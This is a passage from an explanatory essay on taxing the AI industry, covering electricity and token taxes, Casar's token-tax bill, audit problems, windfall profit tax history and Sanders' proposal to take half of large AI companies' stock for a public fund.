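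The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centres reach that cap when they use 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant draw of about 6.2 gigawatts. If they used 80 billion, the refunds would lower the effective rate to 0.75 cents. The cap makes operators' bills more predictable, but the state collects no more from the tax as the industry grows beyond it.

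The tax is small for AI. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, owes about 1.5 cents an hour, or 0.5 percent of the $3.00 in the earlier example. To collect as much as a 3 percent levy on sales, Virginia would have to charge about 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If power costs 8 cents, that would raise electricity bills by 80 percent, including those of data centres that store bank records or stream films. An electricity tax is much better suited to making data centres pay for the strain they put on the grid than to sharing AI's profits.

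Congresswoman Andrea Salinas has introduced a federal version that would charge data centres of more than 1 megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That corresponds to 176 billion kilowatt-hours, about what American data centres used in 2023, so receipts would probably be higher now. Senator Elizabeth Warren also wants to base a tax on AI companies partly on their data centres' energy use. Virginia's first payments were not due until September 2026, and a legislative committee must recommend by 15 December whether and how the state should raise more from the industry.

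Wyden would instead tax the receipts of data-centre operators. That works for a cloud provider, which has rental income. But Google charges itself no rent when it runs its own chatbot on its own machines, so its tax would have to be based on an estimated rent.

### The token as a unit

Developers count tokens to bill their largest customers, as Congressman Greg Casar points out in The American Prospect, so a charge per token looks simple. Mark Cuban, an American investor, suggested a federal charge on providers of up to 50 cents per million tokens. The same charge would be a larger share of the price of a cheap model than of an expensive one.

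| Price per million tokens | Charge | Charge as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $0.50 | 5% |
| $1.00 | $0.50 | 50% |
| $0.10 | $0.50 | 500% |

The cheapest models are mostly small or open-weight, and students, hobbyists and new companies rely on them. With the charge, the expensive model in the table costs 17.5 times as much as the cheapest one, down from 100 times. This would push customers towards the most expensive models, whose developers have the most gains to share.

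It would also tax different uses of the same model unequally. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes. A lawyer who has it read a 20,000-token contract and write a 1,000-token summary pays 12.5 cents, and the charge adds 8 percent. A novelist who has it read 1,000 tokens and write 5,000 pays 13 cents, and the charge adds 2 percent.

Dave Friedman, whose criticism of Cuban's idea Wossnig summarises, argues that a token is a company's internal accounting unit and measures neither value nor work. Each developer writes its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces. If a new tokenizer made the pieces twice as long, the developer would declare half as many tokens for the same text. It could then double its price per token, and customers would pay the same price before tax but less tax. Tokenizers designed mainly for English also tend to cut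 some other languages into many more pieces, so speakers of those languages would pay more tax for the same sentence.

Friedman adds that prices per token have fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. At that rate, a $10 model would cost 5 cents a year later, and Cuban's charge would rise from 5 percent to 1,000 percent of the price unless Congress kept cutting the charge. That rate applies to a fixed level of ability, however, and many customers keep moving to newer and better models, whose prices fall much more slowly. Even so, no legislature could keep a fixed charge at a sensible level for products whose prices range from cents to tens of dollars.

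### A percentage of the bill

A percentage levy avoids most of these problems, because changing the number of tokens doesn't change the amount billed. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10 percent surcharge, roughly the rate of the payroll tax on American employers, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that his company is willing to pay it. Dario Amodei has called his own proposed levy of 3 percent a reasonable solution, although it runs against his economic interest.

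A 10 percent surcharge is added to the customer's bill, so a $100 bill becomes $110 and the government receives 9.1 percent of the total. A 3 percent levy comes out of the developer's revenue, so the customer pays $100 and the developer sends $3 to the government. If sales and pre-tax prices had stayed the same, the surcharge would have raised $3.3 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and the levy would have raised $1.0 billion.

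Exemptions can matter more than the rate. Irwin and colleagues also use 10 percent as their example, but they would tax only sales to final consumers, who supply at most a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. That way, a 10 percent tax would have raised at most $665 million from the company, a third less than Amodei's 3 percent tax on all revenue. They would also exempt small AI companies and could wait to introduce the tax until AI profits reach exceptional levels.

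Senator Brian Schatz was planning a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). "Progressive" means the rate would rise with revenue. "Non-deductible" means companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable profit, so profitable developers would not get the saving that Britain's DST usually allows.

### The House bill and its unemployment trigger

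The most developed token tax before Congress is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Casar introduced with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce and the Committee on Ways and Means, which handles taxes (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The House has not voted on it, and it will lapse if lawmakers do not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

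According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a large developer would owe the higher of two amounts, either 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain transactions with related companies. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar explains that the tax is calculated both ways because developers might change the definition of a token to lower their tax.

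This explanation doesn't quite match the bill, which bases the token calculation on the tokens' market value. Cutting text into fewer pieces doesn't change that value. The token calculation gives the higher amount only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue, which could happen at a developer that provides a lot of free use. A company with $1 billion in revenue that processed $2 billion worth of tokens, half of them for free users, would owe $40 million instead of $30 million. For a company like Anthropic, which mostly charges for use, the bill would probably work as a 3 percent revenue levy, the rate Amodei suggested.

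The rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is at or below 5 percent, and rise by formula above that. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. Casar argues that the tax grows with the problem it is meant to solve. But the rates would rise whatever the cause of unemployment. U-4 passed 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and a similar recession would raise developers' taxes just as their customers cut back.

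The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, named after the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people for work such as building homes, looking after children and reporting local news. The jobs would have to offer health insurance and at least 30 hours a week. Casar compares relying on job training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", and he prefers funding jobs to sending everyone a cheque.

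At the starting rate, the fund would be far too small for mass unemployment. A 3 percent tax on $100 billion of AI revenue would pay for 37,500 jobs at $80,000 each. One additional percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and hiring them all at that cost would take $136 billion, more than the entire revenue being taxed. The plan therefore depends on AI revenue growing enormously if AI causes mass unemployment. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, presents this dependence on revenue as an advantage in the announcement, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). She argues that the tax will raise little if the industry's predictions about jobs are wrong.

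For an open-weight model, the bill would charge the company that runs it, but only if the company uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. If a hospital installed a model and later didn't replace two retiring secretaries, for instance, inspectors would have to decide whether it had used the model to reduce those costs.

Casar's bill is the only federal one of 2026 with such detailed rates, but the idea has spread. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan for displaced workers, and Bill Gates has recently called for taxes on both tokens and robots.

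### How to audit a token tax

Only the developer can see everything a model does to answer a request. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that exploits this by charging customers for all their tokens while reporting fewer to the tax authority. The developer can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways and report the smallest count. It can also run a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or hide the tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers.

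The proposed remedy is a three-stage audit run by the cloud provider whose machines the developer rents. The provider first checks the count from outside the model, using its own logs. Researchers would have to develop the tools for this, such as a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) or a sealed part of the chip that certifies what it computed.

If the outside check fails, the cloud provider applies a norm rate. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway, where the state has long used a reference price instead of the price oil companies declare on sales to their own subsidiaries. If a type of model normally produces 900 tokens per request and a developer reports 300, it pays tax on 900. This limits how much a developer can hide, but a developer whose model really produces 2,000 tokens per request can still report 900 without raising suspicion. A developer whose model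 really produces 300 because its customers want short answers pays three times what it should.

As a last resort, outside auditors inspect the model and its tokenizer directly. Irwin and colleagues want to keep this stage in reserve because developers would have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets. But they concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so a government that introduced the tax today would have to start with inspection.

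The tax they chose makes much of this unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the authority needs to know how much the customer paid, which appears in the developer's accounts and on the customer's invoice. Tax inspectors already compare the two. Counting tokens would matter for a fixed charge per token, for the free use in Casar's bill, or where a developer sells to a related company at an artificially low price.

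Collecting the tax through bills or cloud providers doesn't help with self-hosted models, which have neither. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with monitoring built into the hardware. A tax on chips would reach a company that runs its own model, without any surveillance of what the company does, because it has to buy the machines from someone. Irwin and colleagues therefore welcome combining compute and token taxes.

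### Taxing what businesses buy

Economists' main objection to compute and token taxes comes from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a government can tax consumer goods and services, it should not tax the inputs that businesses buy from one another to produce them. A tax on an input can lead a business to produce wastefully, and the government could have raised the same money without that waste by taxing the finished product.

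Suppose a law firm can review a contract with $6 of tokens and $2 of a lawyer's time, or with $9 of a lawyer's time and no AI. Competition keeps its price equal to its cost. A 20 percent tax on tokens would raise the cost of the AI-assisted review from $8 to $9.20, so the firm would stop using AI and the government would collect nothing. With a 10 percent tax on the finished review instead, the AI-assisted review would still be cheaper, at $8.80 compared with $9.90, so the firm would keep using AI and the government would collect $0.80 per contract.

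| | No tax | 20% tax on tokens | 10% tax on finished reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with AI, including the tax | $8.00 | $9.20 | $8.80 |
| Cost without AI, including the tax | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.90 |
| Method the firm chooses | AI | No AI | AI |
| Client pays | $8.00 | $9.00 | $8.80 |
| Government receives | 0 | 0 | $0.80 |

With the token tax, the firm drops AI, the client pays a dollar more and the government gets nothing, whereas the tax on reviews raises the client's price by less than a dollar and gives the government 80 cents. But a 3 percent tax on tokens would add only 18 cents, so the firm would keep using AI and the government would collect the tax. At low rates, the waste is confined to the few businesses for which AI is barely worthwhile. Economists usually estimate that the waste grows with roughly the square of the rate, so a 3 percent levy would cause about a ninth as much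 waste as a 9 percent levy.

Korinek and Lockwood rely on this rule when they advise exempting businesses from a token tax and leaving taxes on chips and robots for later. A government could collect the token tax through VAT, which most countries outside the United States already have. In a country with VAT, the exemption leaves less AI use untaxed than it seems to, because the law firm's client pays tax on the whole review, including the part of its value that comes from AI. In the United States, state sales taxes often don't cover services like this, so the exemption would leave more AI use untaxed.

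The economist Brian Albrecht, who attacked compute taxes in the Economic Forces newsletter, rightly replies that a tax on final use is just an ordinary sales tax. Europeans already pay VAT on chatbot subscriptions, and Korinek and Lockwood themselves advise governments today to tax most goods at the same rate. An additional tax on chatbots alone would lead some people to hire a human tutor when a chatbot would serve them as well for less. Korinek and Lockwood argue that special rates on some goods might become useful again once few people live from their wages, but that doesn't apply to the economy of 2026.

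Casar's reply to the objection about inputs is that corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI, while token sales rise with its use. That is a reason to think the tax fits the problem, but it doesn't make the law firm's choice any less wasteful. Gates has a better argument. He believes the present system already pushes companies to replace people with machines, because it taxes wages heavily and machines lightly. Across the rich countries in the OECD, taxes make up about a third of what an employer spends on a worker. At that rate, the lawyer takes home about $6 of the law firm's $9.

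Whether this changes the conclusion depends on what the lawyer would do if the firm used AI. If she would do equally valuable work for another firm, her time is worth $9 to the economy, and using $8 of AI and labour instead saves $1. If she would be unemployed and would gladly work for $6, the AI method is wasteful, and the firm chooses it only because her wages are taxed. A token tax could then prevent this waste, although cutting the tax on wages would do so more directly.

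Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz make a related argument: when redistributing income through ordinary taxes is expensive, a tax on technology that replaces workers can encourage inventors to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to work only while human labour remains valuable, because there is little point in steering invention towards helping workers once machines can do nearly everything more cheaply.

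### Which tax lasts if AI does most of the work

The advice changes if AI eventually does nearly all the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy that needs both physical machines, including chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI software can do. The two are complements, so a lot of one is of little use without enough of the other.

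A simple version of their equation shows how this affects the tax base. Let *K* be the amount of hardware and *S* the amount of cognitive work, and give them equal weight. Output is then

*Y* = 2*KS* / (*K* + *S*).

If each factor earns what it adds to output, hardware receives the share *S*/(*K* + *S*) and cognitive work receives *K*/(*K* + *S*). Suppose AI software does all the cognitive work, hardware stays at 100, and the software keeps improving. The last two columns show what a 10 percent tax on each would raise.

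| Cognitive work | Output | Hardware's share | Software's share | 10% tax on software income | 10% tax on hardware income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 160 | 80% | 20% | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| 900 | 180 | 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| 9,900 | 198 | 99% | 1% | 0.2 | 19.6 |

The software becomes so plentiful that an additional unit is worth almost nothing, while every additional chip is valuable because it gives the software something to run on. Output nearly doubles, but almost all of it goes to the owners of the hardware. Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on software income and conclude that it would not reduce inequality in the long run, even if the government paid the proceeds to everyone equally, whereas a tax on chips and robots would still reduce it. They expect a similar decline in software's share of income if people remain essential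 for some tasks, but then part of the income goes to those people.

In the model, the token tax is the better option in the short run. Ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, so taxing their income and sharing out the revenue could reduce inequality more than taxing all capital.

The long-run result is less certain than it looks, because Growiec and colleagues also assume that hardware and cognitive work eventually grow at the same rate. By their own formula, the income shares of hardware and software would then stop changing, and software would keep its part. The token tax fades away only if software keeps outgrowing hardware.

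A real token bill also includes the cost of hardware, which is a large part of what Anthropic spends. Even if competition eliminated the profit on the software, customers would still pay for the chips, and a percentage tax on their bills would still raise money from that part. The tax would miss the chips that companies use for themselves, which could be a very large gap if most work happens inside automated firms.

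Growiec and colleagues compare several other ways to tax the hardware. An electricity tax is easy to collect because the meters already exist, but it might raise too little, since natural resources of all kinds earn less than 5 percent of income today. The AI forecaster Thomas Larsen and colleagues propose capping the total number of chips and robots, auctioning permits to build them and giving the proceeds to citizens. Because companies would pay before building, the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on later income. Governments would have to agree on the cap and monitor the factories.

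Korinek and Lockwood also turn to compute taxes, but for a future in which AI systems own resources and use them for their own purposes, such as building more AI. People would then consume a shrinking share of what the economy produces, and a tax on consumption would miss the rest. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people prefer consumption now to consumption later, commonly estimated at about 4 percent. On data centres worth $1 trillion, that would be $40 billion a year.

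They advise against taxing hardware, with one exception for today's economy, a tax on chipmakers' rents. NVIDIA's margins suggest that it earns a lot of rent. A tax on each chip would not target that rent, because a chipmaker with thin margins would pay just as much per chip. A government that wants to tax only the rent has to measure profit.

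## Windfall profits taxes and taxes paid in shares

A government can tax rent without knowing how much return investors needed. Korinek and Lockwood point to a cash-flow tax, under which a company deducts all its spending at once and gets no deduction for interest. Suppose the rate is 50 percent and investors need a return of 10 percent a year. A company spends $100 million and immediately gets $50 million back from the state. If the project returns $110 million a year later, the company pays $55 million in tax, so its investors have put in $50 million and received $55 million, exactly the 10 percent they needed. If it returns $132 million, they receive $66 million and the state gets $11 million more than before, which is half of the rent. (A deduction for interest would count the cost of the money twice.)

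The tax leaves the decision to invest unchanged only if the state also pays its half when a project fails.

### A gamble on a new model

Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a model that has a 10 percent chance of earning $150 billion and otherwise earns nothing. The model earns $15 billion on average, so the expected gain is $5 billion.

With a 50 percent profit tax and a full loss offset, the developer keeps $70 billion of its $140 billion profit if it succeeds and loses $5 billion if it fails, because the state refunds half the loss. Its expected gain is 0.1 × 70 − 0.9 × 5, or $2.5 billion. The state's expected gain is the other $2.5 billion, and the project goes ahead.

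A tax of 50 percent on profit above $20 billion, with no refund for failures, looks milder than the previous tax. Success leaves the developer $80 billion, more than under the previous tax, but failure costs it the full $10 billion. Its expected gain is 0.1 × $80 billion − 0.9 × $10 billion, or −$1 billion, so it drops the project and the state collects nothing.

Without a tax, or under a tax with a full loss offset, the project is worth doing if its chance of success is above 6.7 percent. The windfall tax raises that threshold to 11.1 percent. If the windfall tax rate were below about 42 percent, the original project would still be worth doing, but the tax would stop projects with slightly worse odds.

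The lack of a refund for losses matters less to a company with other profits. If Google loses $10 billion on a model, it can deduct the loss from its advertising income, which lowers its windfall tax if the group's profit would otherwise exceed the threshold. A developer that sells only AI has no other income to deduct the loss from, so a windfall tax without refunds favours the largest technology companies over their newer rivals.

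Almost no windfall taxes in practice refund companies for part of their losses. Norway's special tax on oil profits, a permanent tax on rent, is an exception. Since 2022 the Norwegian state has paid oil companies the tax value of their losses each year, and it takes 78 percent of their profits, including ordinary corporate tax. Australia's government proposed a 40 percent mining tax with refunds in 2010. The mining industry campaigned against it, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd lost his job within two months, and his successor negotiated a weaker tax. The weaker tax raised A$126 million in its first six months, against a forecast of A$2 billion for the year, and parliament repealed it in 2014.

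### The record

Britain introduced an excess profits duty in 1915. It took 50 percent, and later as much as 80 percent, of the profit a business made above its pre-war level, and it supplied about a quarter of British tax revenue during the war. The duty had a partial loss offset. A business whose profit later fell below the pre-war level could reclaim up to the amount of duty it had already paid, and many did in the slump of the early 1920s.

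In the Second World War the British rate rose to 100 percent. At that rate a company gains nothing by cutting its costs, since the state takes every pound it saves, and in 1941 the government promised to return a fifth of the money after the war. The United States charged up to 95 percent and let companies calculate their normal profit either as their average earnings from 1936 to 1939 or as a percentage of their invested capital, at most 8 percent. These taxes raised a lot of money, but they are weak evidence of how such taxes would affect peacetime investment, because governments were rationing materials and paying for many of the new factories.

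The American windfall profit tax of 1980 taxed barrels of oil rather than profits, at up to 70 percent of the difference between the selling price and a base price set by law. A barrel of old oil with a base price of $13 that sold for $30 owed up to $11.90, largely regardless of what it had cost to produce. Congress expected oil prices to keep rising, but they slid and then collapsed in 1986. Salvatore Lazzari's 2006 evaluation for the Congressional Research Service found that the tax raised $80 billion by 1988, against a projection of $393 billion. Companies could deduct it from their taxable income, so the net gain was about $38 billion. Lazzari estimated that the tax reduced domestic oil production by between 1.2 and 8 percent. Congress repealed it in 1988.

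After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU told its member states to take at least 33 percent of the profits that oil, gas, coal and refining companies made above 120 percent of their 2018–21 average. The European Commission expected this to raise about €25 billion. It hoped to raise up to €117 billion a year from a cap of €180 per megawatt-hour on the revenue of power stations that did not burn gas. But the cap began in December 2022, and electricity prices soon fell too low for it to raise much. In Germany, the average wholesale price fell from about €250 per megawatt-hour in December to under €120 in January.

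Britain's Energy Profits Levy, introduced in May 2022, taxes all profits from North Sea production, not just those above a baseline. It started at 25 percent, on top of the 40 percent that producers already paid. Ministers raised it to 35 percent and then 38 percent, and postponed its end date three times. At first they also gave extra relief for new investment, which meant the state covered 91 pence of each pound a profitable company spent, but they withdrew the extra relief in 2024. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, predicted in November 2022 that the levy would raise about £40 billion over six years. It raised only roughly £6 billion in the first two, mainly because gas prices fell. The OBR expected the 2024 changes to reduce the industry's capital spending by about a quarter.

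Italy's tax on banks failed in a different way. In August 2023 the government announced a 40 percent tax on the extra interest income banks were earning from higher rates. It reportedly expected to raise a little under €3 billion. Bank shares fell sharply the next day, and within a day the finance ministry had capped the tax. The European Central Bank later warned that the tax could weaken banks' capital. The final law let a bank avoid the tax by adding two and a half times the amount it owed to its reserves. Intesa Sanpaolo, the country's largest bank, put about €2.1 billion into reserves instead of paying about €830 million in tax. The other large banks did the same, and the tax raised almost nothing.

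| Tax | What counted as excess | Refund for losses | Forecast | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1915–21 | Profit above the pre-war level | Up to the duty already paid | – | About a quarter of wartime tax revenue |
| US oil, 1980–88 | Price above a legal base price | No | $393 billion | $80 billion, or $38 billion net |
| Britain, energy, from 2022 | All North Sea profit | Carried forward only | About £40 billion over six years | About £6 billion in two years |
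| Italy, banks, 2023 | Growth in interest income | No | Just under €3 billion | Almost nothing |

Most of the shortfalls came from falling prices. A windfall tax depends on the most volatile part of a company's income, and governments usually forecast the revenue when prices are near their peak. The estimates of lost investment are moderate and rather uncertain, partly because the North Sea and many American oilfields were already in decline.

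### An AI developer's normal profit

Oil companies have decades of past profits against which to measure a windfall, but an AI developer may have only past losses. The EU's rule shows the problem this can cause. It treated a negative average profit for 2018–21 as zero, so all of the company's later profit counted as a windfall.

A hypothetical developer loses $2 billion, $5 billion, $5 billion and $4 billion in four successive years and earns $6 billion in the fifth. It owns $5 billion of equipment. The table shows what it would owe in the fifth year under a 50 percent windfall tax, depending on how the law defines normal profit.

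| Normal profit | Taxable windfall | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past four years, with a loss counted as zero | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 8 percent of the equipment's value | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 8 percent of the equipment plus past losses | $4.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| The first $20 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever it takes to recover past losses with 10 percent interest | 0 | 0 |

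The developer has still lost $10 billion over the five years, yet it pays $3 billion under the first rule. The rule based on equipment is hardly better, because developers rent much of their computing power and record research and training as running costs. Their accounts therefore show little invested capital, even if they have spent heavily on their models.

The last rule, which carries losses forward with interest, is the closest to a tax on rent. Australia has long used a version of it for offshore oil. By the fifth year, the developer's losses would have grown to $20 billion with interest, and after the $6 billion profit it would still have $14 billion to recover. The drawback is political, because Anthropic would probably pay nothing for years while its revenue multiplied. The rule also doesn't help developers that never make a profit, so it only partly replaces refunds.

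In 2026, a windfall tax on the whole AI supply chain would mainly tax profits from chips. If the law treated an operating profit of 30 percent of sales as normal, a 33 percent tax on profit above that level would have raised about $14 billion from NVIDIA in the quarter that ended in October and nothing from Anthropic.

### Profit that can move

AI developers can shift profits abroad more easily than oil companies, whose oilfields cannot be moved and whose product has a public price. A developer's most valuable assets are model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software and know-how, and it can assign ownership of them to a subsidiary in almost any country. Suppose its German subsidiary earns €10 billion from customers and spends €4 billion on computing power and staff. If the German subsidiary also pays a €5.5 billion royalty to an affiliate that owns the weights and is based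 in a low-tax country, only €0.5 billion of profit remains in Germany for a windfall tax.

Tax authorities can challenge the royalty if it differs from what unrelated companies would have agreed on. But no developer sells its best weights to unrelated companies, so there is no market price to compare it with. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinational companies moved more than a third of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. A high windfall tax rate gives companies even more reason to move profits.

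### Surprise taxes

A tax on profits from past investments cannot change the decisions that produced them. Britain's 1997 windfall tax on privatised utilities is a best-case example. The government multiplied each company's average annual profit in its first years after privatisation by nine, subtracted the price at which the state had sold it, and took 23 percent of the difference. Every number in the formula was already fixed, so the companies could not reduce the bill. The tax raised £5.2 billion, almost exactly what the Treasury had expected.

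A government can surprise investors with a windfall tax only once, however. If investors in the $10 billion model think there is a 30 percent chance that a government will introduce the 50 percent tax above $20 billion after the model succeeds, their expected gain falls from $5 billion to $3.2 billion before any law exists. At an 83 percent chance, it falls to zero. Repeated changes like those Britain made to its energy levy lead investors to raise their estimates of that chance.

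A tax on AI developers would no longer be a complete surprise. Politicians in several countries have proposed taxing them in 2026, and people who invest now have presumably taken this into account. A one-off tax on the developers' existing value would still fall on early investors, who bought shares when nobody was discussing one. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to introduce a tax of this kind, payable in shares.

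### The Sanders bill

On 18 June 2026 Sanders published the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their stock to a public fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

The companies would pay with new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, so existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with several classes of stock would issue shares of each class in proportion. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund the same number.

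The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the fund would take half of that part only. Seven commissioners appointed by the president would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose representatives for each company's board.

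Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. But the fund could not be required to sell shares to make payouts, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Since private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. That is more than twice NVIDIA's annualized operating income for the latest quarter, and the AI developers have hardly any profit to distribute.

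### The case for shares

The idea of taxing AI developers in shares comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They argue that a profit tax would reach AI companies too late, because technology firms tend to lose money for years and earn large profits only once they dominate a market. A developer can pay a tax in shares while it is still losing money, without using any cash. The tax also reaches profits wherever the company books them, since a share in the parent company is a claim on all its subsidiaries. A foreign investor, such as a Saudi state fund, would bear its part of the cost because its stake would shrink.

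They cite the unusual precedent of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23 percent stake in the company to people whose faces it had collected. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see public ownership of AI similarly, as compensation for the data, creative work and jobs that the industry has taken from the public. Their proposal stops short of a controlling stake, and Sanders's 50 percent goes well beyond it.

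Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, recalls an older, related proposal by the economist Dean Baker to replace the corporate income tax with government shareholdings, which would now be 21 percent of each company. Baker argued that the tax already makes the state a partner, since it takes 21 percent of profits and lets companies deduct losses from later profits. The state would be a more reliable partner as a shareholder, because it would bear its share of a loss at once, even if the company never made another profit.

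Sanders's version would come on top of existing taxes, as Bearer-Friend also recommends in Stanford Law School's *The Case for a Public Share in AI* (2026). A company would first pay 21 cents of each dollar of profit in corporate tax, and its private owners would then have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, or 39.5 cents.

### Why a share stake resembles a loss offset

If the public fund already owns half of a developer that has enough cash for the $10 billion gamble, the private shareholders risk $5 billion, because half of the cash is theirs. If the model succeeds, they get half of the $150 billion. Their expected gain is $2.5 billion, the same as with the 50 percent profit tax and full refunds, but the government doesn't have to pay a refund to a failed company. An investment that is worthwhile for the company as a whole is also worthwhile for both the fund and the private shareholders.

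If the companies' value fell, the Treasury would not have to pay anything, but the fund would lose half of whatever the companies lost. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, is therefore wrong to say that companies and not the government would bear the losses. The similarity to a loss offset depends on the fund sharing those losses.

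The similarity ends when the company needs new money. Suppose it sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for the gamble and must give the public fund an equal number for free. Private investors provide all $10 billion but own only half of the result.

| Private investors' gain, in $ billions | Model succeeds (10%) | Model fails (90%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | +140 | −10 | +5 |
| 50% profit tax, losses refunded | +70 | −5 | +2.5 |
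| 50% tax above $20 billion, no refunds | +80 | −10 | −1 |
| Half-public company spends its own cash | +70 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Half-public company sells shares and matches them | +65 | −10 | −2.5 |

Under the matching rule, a project financed by new shares has to be worth at least twice its cost before private investors gain. A company could avoid the rule by borrowing, but lenders rarely finance projects with a 90 percent chance of failure. The rule would also double the cost of paying staff in shares, since the company would have to issue a share to the fund for every share it gave an employee.

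Young companies have a similar problem. An investor who puts $10 billion into a start-up before it reaches $200 million in receipts bears the full loss if the company fails, but loses half the value of the stake to the tax if it succeeds. The expected loss is again $2.5 billion. So Sanders's tax is close to neutral only for companies that have already paid it and can finance themselves.

The matching rule is meant to stop companies from shrinking the public stake by issuing shares cheaply to insiders. Shares sold at a fair price don't cause that problem. Suppose a half-public company worth $100 billion sold $10 billion of new shares, without matching them, to finance a project worth $15 billion. The company would then be worth $115 billion. The new investors would own $10 billion, and the fund and the old private owners would each own $52.5 billion, up from $50 billion, though the fund's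 stake would fall to about 46 percent. Congress could therefore remove most of the disincentive by exempting shares sold at market price, if it accepted that the public would sometimes own less than half.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment in AI, because the new shares would dilute what investors get. They consider this a smaller danger than the harms of AI and expect the industry's high share prices to withstand it. They don't estimate the effect, which would be weaker under their version because it takes a smaller stake.

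### Tax or expropriation

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that the bill violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The article reasons that stock is property, and that the Supreme Court found a taking even when New York required a landlord to allow a small cable box on the roof. It adds that calling the seizure a tax doesn't make it constitutional, because the government could then take half of anyone's house the same way. The article also rejects Sanders's moral argument that AI embodies humanity's collective knowledge, on the grounds that cars and refrigerators do too and that authors can sue developers who illegally copied their work.

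Professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. Their longer article adds that issuing new shares dilutes the existing ones without confiscating them. The government can also tax for the general welfare without paying compensation, which is why ordinary income tax isn't a taking.

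They admit that courts distinguish taxes from takings partly by whether the asset is fungible (one unit is as good as another), and that nobody has tested this for shares. Shares in a listed company such as NVIDIA are nearly as fungible as oyster shells, and shares in a private company are less so. The control that comes with the shares makes the bill look more like a taking, since a tax doesn't normally give the government a seat on the board. Congress could strengthen its case by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay it in cash or non-voting shares, but a tax in dollars would require someone to value the companies.

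Another objection is that Norway and Alaska built their public wealth funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Sanders answers that the public's writing, art and code are such a resource. That is a reason for some payment, but it doesn't explain why the right amount is half of every company, or why a maker of robots or cooling equipment should pay for copied writing.

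### Valuation

One attraction of a tax paid in shares is that the state can collect half of a company without knowing its value. If Anthropic were worth $1.8 trillion, the low end of the valuations reported before its listing, it would owe stock worth $900 billion. If it were worth $600 billion, it would owe the same number of shares, worth $300 billion. A wealth tax paid in cash would require an accurate valuation.

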